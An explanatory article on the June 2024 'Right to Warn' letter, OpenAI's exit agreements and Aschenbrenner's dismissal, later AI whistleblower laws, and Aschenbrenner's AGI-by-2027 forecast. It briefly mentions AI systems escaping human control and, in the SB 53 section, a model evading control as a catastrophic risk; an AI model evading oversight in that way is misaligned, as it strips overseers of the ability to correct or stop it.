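# The Right to Warn Letter and Situational Awareness: The First Week of June 2024 in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #67"

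## OpenAI in spring 2024 and what "AI #67" reported

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, to let their staff warn the public about risks. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI. On the same day Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness* forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, by about 2027.

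Zvi Mowshowitz posts a long weekly roundup of AI news on his own site and on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about the dangers of AI. Each issue sorts dozens of announcements, papers and online arguments under recurring headings, and he gives his opinion on most of them. In "AI #67", posted on LessWrong on 7 June, he put the essays and the letter at the top of a list of things he had not yet had time to write about. Seven months of conflict at OpenAI had led up to both.

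### The departures

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid in his communications". Fortune (2023) noted that the board had not explained this charge. Altman returned within days, after nearly all the staff had signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Helen Toner, a former director, did not give details until May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her saying, among other things, that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

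The next people to leave worked on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what its developers or users intend. Aschenbrenner, an early member of the team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this was difficult because the standard method of the time trained models on the judgments of human raters, and no rater can judge a million lines of code that no human understands.

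Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Sutskever's farewell was friendly, but Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported.

One of his complaints was about computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time, and had used the promise to recruit. In *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, a May episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Mowshowitz summarised press reports that the team had asked for only a fraction of its share and had repeatedly been unable to get it. He thought the promise was modest to begin with, because he expected OpenAI's computing power to grow tenfold in two years, which would have reduced the promised amount to about 2% of the total. By August, a former researcher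 was estimating that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

### The exit papers

That researcher was Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. His departure led to the company's exit terms becoming public.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity units that carried a claim on future profits. Equity that an employee has already earned is called vested, and a company ordinarily cannot take it back. OpenAI's terms required a departing employee to sign a "general release", which usually means a waiver of legal claims. The document employees received on leaving went much further, because it included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. It also had a confidentiality clause so broad that merely acknowledging the agreement broke it, as the journalist Kelsey Piper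 wrote in a Vox report that Willison quotes.

According to a Vox passage that Hasnain reposted, the separation letter said that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. An employee who refused, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose equity that Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. In a statement of 4 June, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said he had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest much more in safety as its systems improved, but had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the money. He told the company that he thought the policy was unethical and that he could not sign, and the company accepted his decision. After the terms became public, OpenAI restored his equity.

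Altman apologised in May, saying that he "did not know this was happening and I should have", as Gizmodo reported. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. Vox then published documents that made both statements harder to accept. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, and according to Business Insider these papers gave the company sweeping powers over former employees' holdings. A chief executive may sign such papers without studying every clause, but Kwon had signed the separation letter, which stated the threat in one plain sentence.

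OpenAI began emailing former employees to release them from their non-disparagement agreements, but the wording varied. It fully released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from the provision. He was still barred from revealing that the provision had existed, so he kept quiet at first and wrote back to ask for permission. OpenAI told other former employees only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which Mowshowitz considered a much weaker assurance. Beth Barnes, another former employee, pointed out that her contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email was unclear. Piper, who had followed the matter most closely, was nonetheless confident that OpenAI had retracted the contract widely.

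OpenAI kept a less obvious hold over its former staff, who could sell their units only in sales it organised. CNBC, which Mowshowitz quotes, found that in at least two of these sales former employees could each sell up to $2 million worth of units, and current employees up to $10 million. OpenAI also had the right to buy units back at "fair market value", which worried people who had told the tax authorities, when they received their grants, that this value was zero. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or forced a sale at $0, and that it did not expect to change its new policy of offering everyone the same terms.

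It is hard to say how much the clause silenced people. Barnes doubted that fear for her equity had ever affected what she said. In her experience, researchers kept quiet more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements and the informal ways a company can make life difficult for critics or their colleagues.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The detailed account that later circulated is Aschenbrenner's own, from his interview with Patel.

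By his account, it began in 2023 with an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed it to colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to two or so board members. The leadership was displeased. He received a formal warning, and someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

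In spring 2024 a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AGI and government involvement, his team's loyalty to the company, and his conduct during the board crisis, when he had declined to sign the employees' letter. OpenAI searched his files and messages. He said the leak it found was a brainstorming document on preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he pressed OpenAI to name the confidential part, it cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider this a secret, because the Superalignment team had publicly announced a four-year horizon.

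OpenAI also made the lesser charges that he had not been forthcoming about who had received the document and that he had told outsiders AGI would become a government project. But he says OpenAI told him that the earlier warning over the security memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning".

He was just short of his "cliff", the date on which a new employee's first equity vests. OpenAI offered him the equity anyway, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit papers, and he declined. He acknowledged that his position differed from Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo stood to lose equity he had already earned, whereas an offer of unearned equity in return for a signature looks more like ordinary severance.

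OpenAI denied the central claim. Its fullest answer came in July 2024 in a New York Times report, reprinted as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also rejected his description of OpenAI's security. OpenAI gave Business Insider a similar denial, which NDTV carried.

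The Times reported that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not inform the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. According to the Times, Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the breach. Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company.

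These dates do not fit his story. He told Patel that he wrote the memo as an employee and that the incident happened a few weeks later. Either he meant a different incident or one of the accounts is wrong. A footnote to the interview transcript adds only that an item previously linked there was not the incident he meant.

Aschenbrenner's account of why he was fired is far more detailed than Bourgeois's statement, which did not explain what was so sensitive about the brainstorming document. Still, the evidence that the memo was the deciding factor is his own report of what the company told him. Mowshowitz, writing in June before these denials, said the leak was a pretext if Aschenbrenner's statements were true and complete.

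### The contents of "AI #67"

Mowshowitz had written almost nothing for five days because of a trip to LessOnline, a conference for writers and readers associated with LessWrong, so he opened "AI #67" with a list of pending topics in rough order of priority. Aschenbrenner's thesis came first and the fallout at OpenAI, including the letter, came second, but the issue analyses neither. Further down, he mentions Patel's four-and-a-half-hour interview with Aschenbrenner and promises to get to it soon.

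He gave much of the space to SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Amendments that week narrowed the bill to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Mowshowitz supported the bill and welcomed many of the changes, but thought one of them had severely weakened it.

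Another amendment would make a developer responsible for a model it had modified once it had spent at least 25% of the computing power used to train the original. Nick Moran, a commentator Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out a gap. If a company released a model trained with 8 × 10^26 operations, responsibility would shift only when another developer had added 2 × 10^26. That developer could add 1.5 × 10^26, more than the bill's threshold for a large model, and the first company would still be responsible for the result. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone would do this or that a court would punish the first company for it. He proposed shifting responsibility at 25% or at the threshold, whichever came first.

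Mowshowitz had predicted that the loudest opponents would not change their minds, and the early reactions mostly matched his prediction. Andrew Critch, a sceptic, approved of the narrower definition. Dean Ball, a more committed critic, conceded that the bill had become easier to comply with, but he still saw it as aimed at future open-source models. He also asked how a developer would know the market price of computing power, on which the $100 million test depended. Mowshowitz accepted this point and suggested that the state publish an official figure. Andrew Ng, the machine learning researcher, repeated objections that Mowshowitz thought had not applied even to the original text. A week later, in *AI #68*, Mowshowitz judged the debate slightly better than he had expected.

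The legislature passed the bill after further changes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. "AI #67" had already reported his warning about the burden of overregulation. One of his stated reasons for the veto was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. That objection fits poorly with the June amendments, because the cost test was meant to reassure small developers.

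Mowshowitz was also unhappy with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had the strongest reputation for caution among AI companies. He read a retrospective by its co-founder Jack Clark as another warning against regulation from a company that seldom spelled out the dangers regulation was meant to address. He understood why Anthropic said little in public, since people read promises into everything it said. But he argued that outsiders have to judge by the evidence they have, and that a company's failure to send signals of good faith that require sacrifice is itself evidence. He wanted to know what Anthropic had promised about not advancing the state of the art, and what would hold it to its safety policy when it could change most of that policy by following its own procedures. He also faulted it for not giving the British government early access to Claude Opus, though he praised its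 anonymous hotline for staff who suspected breaches of the policy.

The shortest of these arguments, about antitrust, has held up best. US antitrust agencies were preparing to investigate leading AI companies, which Mowshowitz thought was absurd because two rivals had caught up with OpenAI within a year. He wanted the government instead to grant the companies a limited antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate on safety without fear of prosecution. The legal risk is real because US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, and a joint decision to delay a dangerous model could look like such an agreement.

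The question reached a court in September 2026, when subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Mowshowitz's remedy has found less support than his diagnosis. Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

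Mowshowitz covered both of his urgent topics within ten days of "AI #67". He posted a selection of quotations from the essays on 7 June and his notes on the interview, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, on 10 June. He published his analysis of the essays on 14 June and *OpenAI #8*, which covers the letter and the dismissal, on 17 June.

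## The letter of 4 June and what became of its four demands

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed by Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten colleagues, begins with risks that AI companies had themselves acknowledged, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. The signatories hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could keep these risks in check. But they expected the companies to avoid effective oversight because they had strong financial reasons to, and doubted that special forms of corporate governance would change this.

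They also argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. In June 2024 the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company that might be ignoring those concerns. Whistleblower protection, meaning law or company policy that forbids punishing people who report wrongdoing or danger, did not solve this because it mostly covers reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

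The two signatories from Google DeepMind were Kumar, who had left, and Neel Nanda, who was still there. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who were then at OpenAI, so Nanda was the only current employee of either company to give his name. He said he had nothing to warn about at DeepMind or Anthropic, his former employer, and that he particularly wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. Deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

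The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
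3. The company will support a culture of open criticism in which staff may also take concerns to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the promise about confidential information, staff should never release confidential material unnecessarily. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, they would have to try it before going to the public. Until then, they would remain free to do so directly.

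### The dispute over confidential information

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but its official response did not address the letter's principles. Google declined to comment. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, gave the most substantial reply. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of the exchange in *OpenAI #8*.

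Achiam agreed that some form of whistleblower protection was necessary. He objected to letting safety staff publish confidential information on their own judgement, which he thought could be dangerous and would in effect let them disclose whatever they chose. He also thought the demand would undermine a working arrangement. Staff at the leading companies had long talked publicly about the chance of an AI catastrophe, with their leaders' support, on the understanding that they would not leak. If safety researchers reserved the right to leak, he expected product teams to stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. He would have accepted a narrower request to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

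Achiam overstated the letter's scope, given the condition it contains. But the signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and in practice that would often be the employee who wanted to publish. They also wrote as though no adequate process existed yet, so a company that adopted the principles that week would have had to tolerate public disclosures until it built one.

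Two of the signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, explained that this pressure was meant to get companies to create a procedure that people would actually use. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI, at least, would probably not create one unless it faced consequences for failing to.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed Achiam's prediction about meetings. Colleagues had brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that people can object strongly and still be welcome in such discussions, but weaker evidence about leaks, since she was describing objections made inside the company.

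Hilton based his defence of the letter on the companies' own safety promises. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, was thorough, but that commercial pressure might leave the teams carrying it out too little time to do the work properly. An employee who noticed this could turn only to the company. If she went public, the company could fire her and sue her for damages. Until shortly before the letter, OpenAI's sign-on agreements had also put at risk the vested equity of anyone it fired for cause, including for breaking confidentiality. Hilton credited the company with withdrawing that clause.

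Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, though he wished the companies luck with creating a culture of open criticism. He thought the fourth, a promise about confidential information, went too far. He did not expect any company to keep a promise not to retaliate, and he thought the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage.

He still wanted leakers to have some protection. He distinguished losing a job from losing equity or being sued, and thought it reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist people for raising the alarm. He preferred a company procedure backed by a regulator that could receive secrets in confidence. If both failed and the danger was grave enough, he thought an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences, which he called a duty to warn rather than a right.

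His preferred solution depended on a regulator that did not yet exist. Lawrence Lessig, who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, raised a related problem in an article for CNN: employees' right to report illegal activity is of no use when unsafe conduct is legal. Each new legal duty on AI companies therefore widens what their staff can safely report, and much of the progress since 2024 has come this way.

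### What the companies changed

The companies have done the most to meet the demand on non-disparagement agreements. As far as Kelsey Piper knew, OpenAI had released everyone who signed its agreements after 2019, except those whose agreements bound both sides, such as Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI did not reliably contact people who had signed earlier, but it released them when they asked.

Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it.

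These releases left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place, and Barnes considered these the bigger obstacle. The same month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They alleged that the agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to government whistleblower rewards. Federal securities rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the commission. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

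OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic already had its anonymous hotline. Both let staff raise concerns within the company, but the signatories had also wanted an anonymous channel to regulators and to an independent organisation.

It is harder to judge whether companies have become more tolerant of criticism. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a case from January 2026 in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies. Sayidali and her co-authors campaign for stronger protections and see the case as part of a pattern. The timing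 is suspicious, but they concede it would be almost impossible to prove retaliation.

### What the law protects

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had complied with every law. It would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

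Newsom signed a narrower successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), exactly a year after the veto. The act took effect on 1 January 2026 and protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees. A covered employee may report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, and needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true.

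SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The law was in force by the time of the concerns about child safety at OpenAI, but they would probably have fallen outside this definition.

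Under SB 53, covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Newspapers and independent safety organisations are not on the list. Companies may not use contracts to block the permitted reports, but the law does not stop them from using contracts to forbid public criticism.

Within these limits the protections are strong. An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This eases the difficulty Sayidali and her co-authors describe, since nobody has to prove what a manager was thinking.

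SB 53 also requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an anonymous internal reporting process. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. This comes close to the letter's demand for an anonymous route to the board.

Another provision addresses Hilton's argument about voluntary commitments. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that skips tests promised in its framework is now breaking the law, and its employees may report it. Staff who do not work on risk can report such violations under California's general whistleblower statute. It is too early to tell how many people have used these rights, because the Attorney General's first anonymised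 summary is not due until 2027.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with a section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Amendments removed the whole section three months later, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois adopted protections close to California's, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois internal reporting process as an advance on California's, although California's SB 53 contains the same monthly updates and quarterly summaries.

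There is still no federal law for AI whistleblowers in private companies. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, which would go beyond SB 53 in several ways. It would cover all current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report violations of federal law and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. They could also report security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI.

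The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and people inside the company with authority to act. An employee who won her case would get her job back, with double back pay and damages. No employment contract could waive these rights. Like SB 53, the bill would not protect someone who goes to the press.

The bill has stalled. As of June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no action after the day the bill was introduced and referred to a Senate committee. That month two of the bill's sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress considers essential to pass.

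The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but a vote to bring the Senate version to the floor failed by 50 to 46. The government watchdog POGO (2026), which reported the vote in September, expected that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only its committee's text. The negotiators would then have to add any protections missing from both versions. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026).

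The European Union instead extended an existing law, its 2019 whistleblower directive. Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces, applies the directive to reports of breaches of the act. The protection took effect on 2 August 2026, though some member states may be late in implementing it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the act. The protection covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, whether or not they work on risk.

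Whistleblowers can report anonymously through an encrypted online tool to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally reports back on its follow-up within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since August it has been able to demand documents, gain access to models and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). With these powers, the office is close to the regulator that Mowshowitz wanted in 2024.

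The directive also contains the nearest legal equivalent of the letter's most disputed demand. Article 15 protects people who go public if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that the authorities would fail to act or expose them to retaliation. These rules specify much of what the letter left vague, because they set deadlines for a response and let a court decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable. But they apply only to breaches of EU law.

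### An employee who thinks the testing was too short

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company believes the company released a model after a week of safety tests when the model needed a month. No law required the longer testing.

In June 2024 she had almost no protection in California. The state's whistleblower statute covered people who reasonably believed they were reporting a violation of law, and she had no violation to report. The same was true in most other states. New York was the exception, because its general labour law also protects reports to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the whistleblower directive did not yet cover the AI Act. According to the law firm Kinstellar, the directive already covered related areas such as product safety and data protection, so she would have had to fit her complaint into one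 of those.

In California, her protection now depends on her job and on what the company has published. If its framework promised a month of testing, the short test breaks SB 53, and she can report it whatever her role. If the framework promised nothing so specific, SB 53 protects her only if she works on safety risks and reasonably believes that the release creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. In either case, she could not safely give a journalist confidential test results.

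Little has changed for her elsewhere in the US. New York's general law still helps, and Illinois will offer roughly the same terms as California from January 2027. The federal bill would probably protect her wherever she worked, but only if the danger was substantial and specific.

She is best placed in the EU, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. A week of testing may well fall short of that duty. If she has reasonable grounds to think so, she can report it to the AI Office and keep her protection even if she is wrong. If the office then fails to act in time, she can go public.

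## The forecast of AGI by 2027, its first critics and its record

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave dates for his predictions, unlike the signatories of the letter, who did not say how soon the dangers they feared might arrive. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which was his test for AGI. He thought that robotics might take longer and that regulation could slow adoption in fields such as medicine, but that neither would matter much once AI could improve itself.

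### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The computing power that companies used to train leading models had been growing by about half an OOM a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms were reducing the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate. He multiplied the two to get effective compute, which grew by about one OOM a year.

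Aschenbrenner forecast a 100,000-fold increase over "four years". At one OOM a year, his trends would take five years to produce that increase and would produce only a 10,000-fold increase in four. But his dating was loose, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than five years before the end of 2027. His range was also wide, at three to six OOMs in total, with two to three from larger computing clusters and one to three from algorithms.

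He compared this increase with the step from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, implied that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-2. Better algorithms added another one or two OOMs, for a total of 4.5 to 6. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent story, while GPT-4 beat most high-school students on their exams. Aschenbrenner argued that another step of this size would probably produce models that outperformed people with PhDs.

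Of these claims, the one about training compute is the best documented. Algorithmic progress was well measured in image recognition, where efficiency improved by about half an OOM a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, but with more uncertainty, and the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods.

Aschenbrenner's scale of ability rests on his own judgement. He placed GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at elementary school and GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-schooler, while admitting that such comparisons were "difficult and flawed". His forecast requires the next five orders of magnitude to add about as much ability as the last five, but nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude separate a high-schooler from a research engineer.

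Another source of progress was what he called unhobbling, meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He left it off his graph because it was hard to quantify. Getting a model to reason step by step could improve its results on maths problems by more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, found that tools, supporting software and better training after the initial run raised GPT-4's score on METR's agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40%.

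Aschenbrenner expected a particularly large gain from letting models think for longer. In 2024 they could make good use of a few hundred tokens, or word fragments, of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. He estimated the possible gain using a result from the board game Hex, where about 1.2 OOMs more computing power during play made up for one OOM less in training. At that rate, four OOMs of extra thinking would match about three OOMs of extra training. He presented this as a possibility, since language models might not behave like Hex programs.

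Aschenbrenner thought the main threat to his forecast was a shortage of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, contained only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the data stopped helping after about 16 passes. He conceded "a very real chance things stall out", but guessed that companies would get round the problem by having models practise, much as the Go program AlphaGo had become superhuman by playing against itself.

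### From AGI to superintelligence

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could follow within about a year of AGI. He calculated that when AGI arrived there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and soon to run them at ten or more times human speed. If they improved algorithms ten times as fast as people had, they would make a decade of progress, or five orders of magnitude, in one year. He considered this as large a step as the one from preschooler to high-schooler, but starting from an expert's level.

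He therefore assumed that roughly a million times more research effort would produce ten times the progress. For most of the essay, he argued that possible bottlenecks would not prevent this.

Aschenbrenner thought the most important obstacle was limited computing power for experiments, because the automated researchers would have no more of it than their human predecessors. He argued that they would use it better. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments could reduce the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. His friend James Bradbury asked why, if extra researchers helped so much, thousands of academics contributed so little to progress at the leading companies. Bradbury attributed this to their lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner answered that most of the academics had been working on other problems and did not know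 the companies' unpublished methods.

Another difficulty is that the last part of a job may be the hardest to automate, leaving people as the bottleneck. Aschenbrenner thought this might add a couple of years. In his slower timetable, AI that could do engineering work, with some blind spots, would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27. In 2027–28, AI would do more than 90% of the research and at least triple its pace, and the tenfold acceleration would come in 2028–29.

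He also accepted that ideas get harder to find. But he estimated that algorithms had improved a hundredfold in four years while the research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold, so the added research seemed to more than make up for the growing difficulty. This calculation attributes all the progress to researchers, but by his own trend, training compute also grew about a hundredfold over those years, and computing power for experiments probably grew with it. If much of the progress came from the extra chips, adding only researchers would achieve less than he expected.

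The research organisation Forethought examined the same feedback loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* It pointed out that if better software alone can keep progress accelerating, dangerous capabilities could emerge very suddenly despite limits on hardware.

### The cost and the electricity

Aschenbrenner converted his computing trend into money and power in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. His rough estimates were:

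| Year | Cost of the largest training cluster | Power it needs | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $500 million | 10 megawatts | not given |
| 2024 | billions of dollars | 100 megawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2028 | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

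A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and 100 gigawatts is more than 20% of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner thought that AGI would probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less, and that the trillion-dollar one might be for superintelligence.

He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than money or chips. He proposed using natural gas, since about 1,200 new wells could supply the 100-gigawatt cluster and efficient gas plants took about two years to build. He expected revenue to justify the spending. By extending OpenAI's early growth, he estimated that a large technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026.

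### The first objections

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who knew Aschenbrenner from OpenAI's Superalignment team, called the essays "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read" in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*. He liked that Aschenbrenner looked at how far models had come in five years and projected forward, while most people looked only at what models still could not do.

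A reader asked Aaronson how anyone could know that the cost of further intelligence would not rise exponentially. Aaronson agreed that nobody knew, but he thought that after the surprise of ChatGPT, the burden of proof lay with people who saw no appreciable chance of serious danger soon. Another reader, Izzy Grosof, replied that GPT-4's exam results mostly showed how little of a high-school student's ability the exams measured. Grosof predicted that language models would be useful for things like autocomplete and not much else.

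Zvi Mowshowitz also considered the school-age scale more flawed than Aschenbrenner did, though he thought it might still give roughly the right answer. In his analysis of the essays, he gave an 85% chance that the straight-line trends in inputs such as computing power, and in models' prediction error, would continue for a while. If they did, he gave only about a 50% chance that abilities would follow roughly as Aschenbrenner expected, and he said he was very unsure of that second estimate. Together these imply about a 43% chance of both, without a strict deadline of 2027. He still agreed that AI able to replace a remote worker by the end of 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and a prediction market he had set up on it stood at 33%.

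A self-described AI pessimist complained that Aschenbrenner used "order of magnitude" (OOM) for computing power, for better algorithms and for ability without making clear which he meant. This is partly unfair, because Aschenbrenner defined effective compute in terms of training compute and admitted that unhobbling was hard to convert into those terms. The pessimist's point about unhobbling is better, because if GPT-4 has the intelligence of a high-schooler but is "hobbled", any failure can be blamed on the hobbling, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against the comparison.

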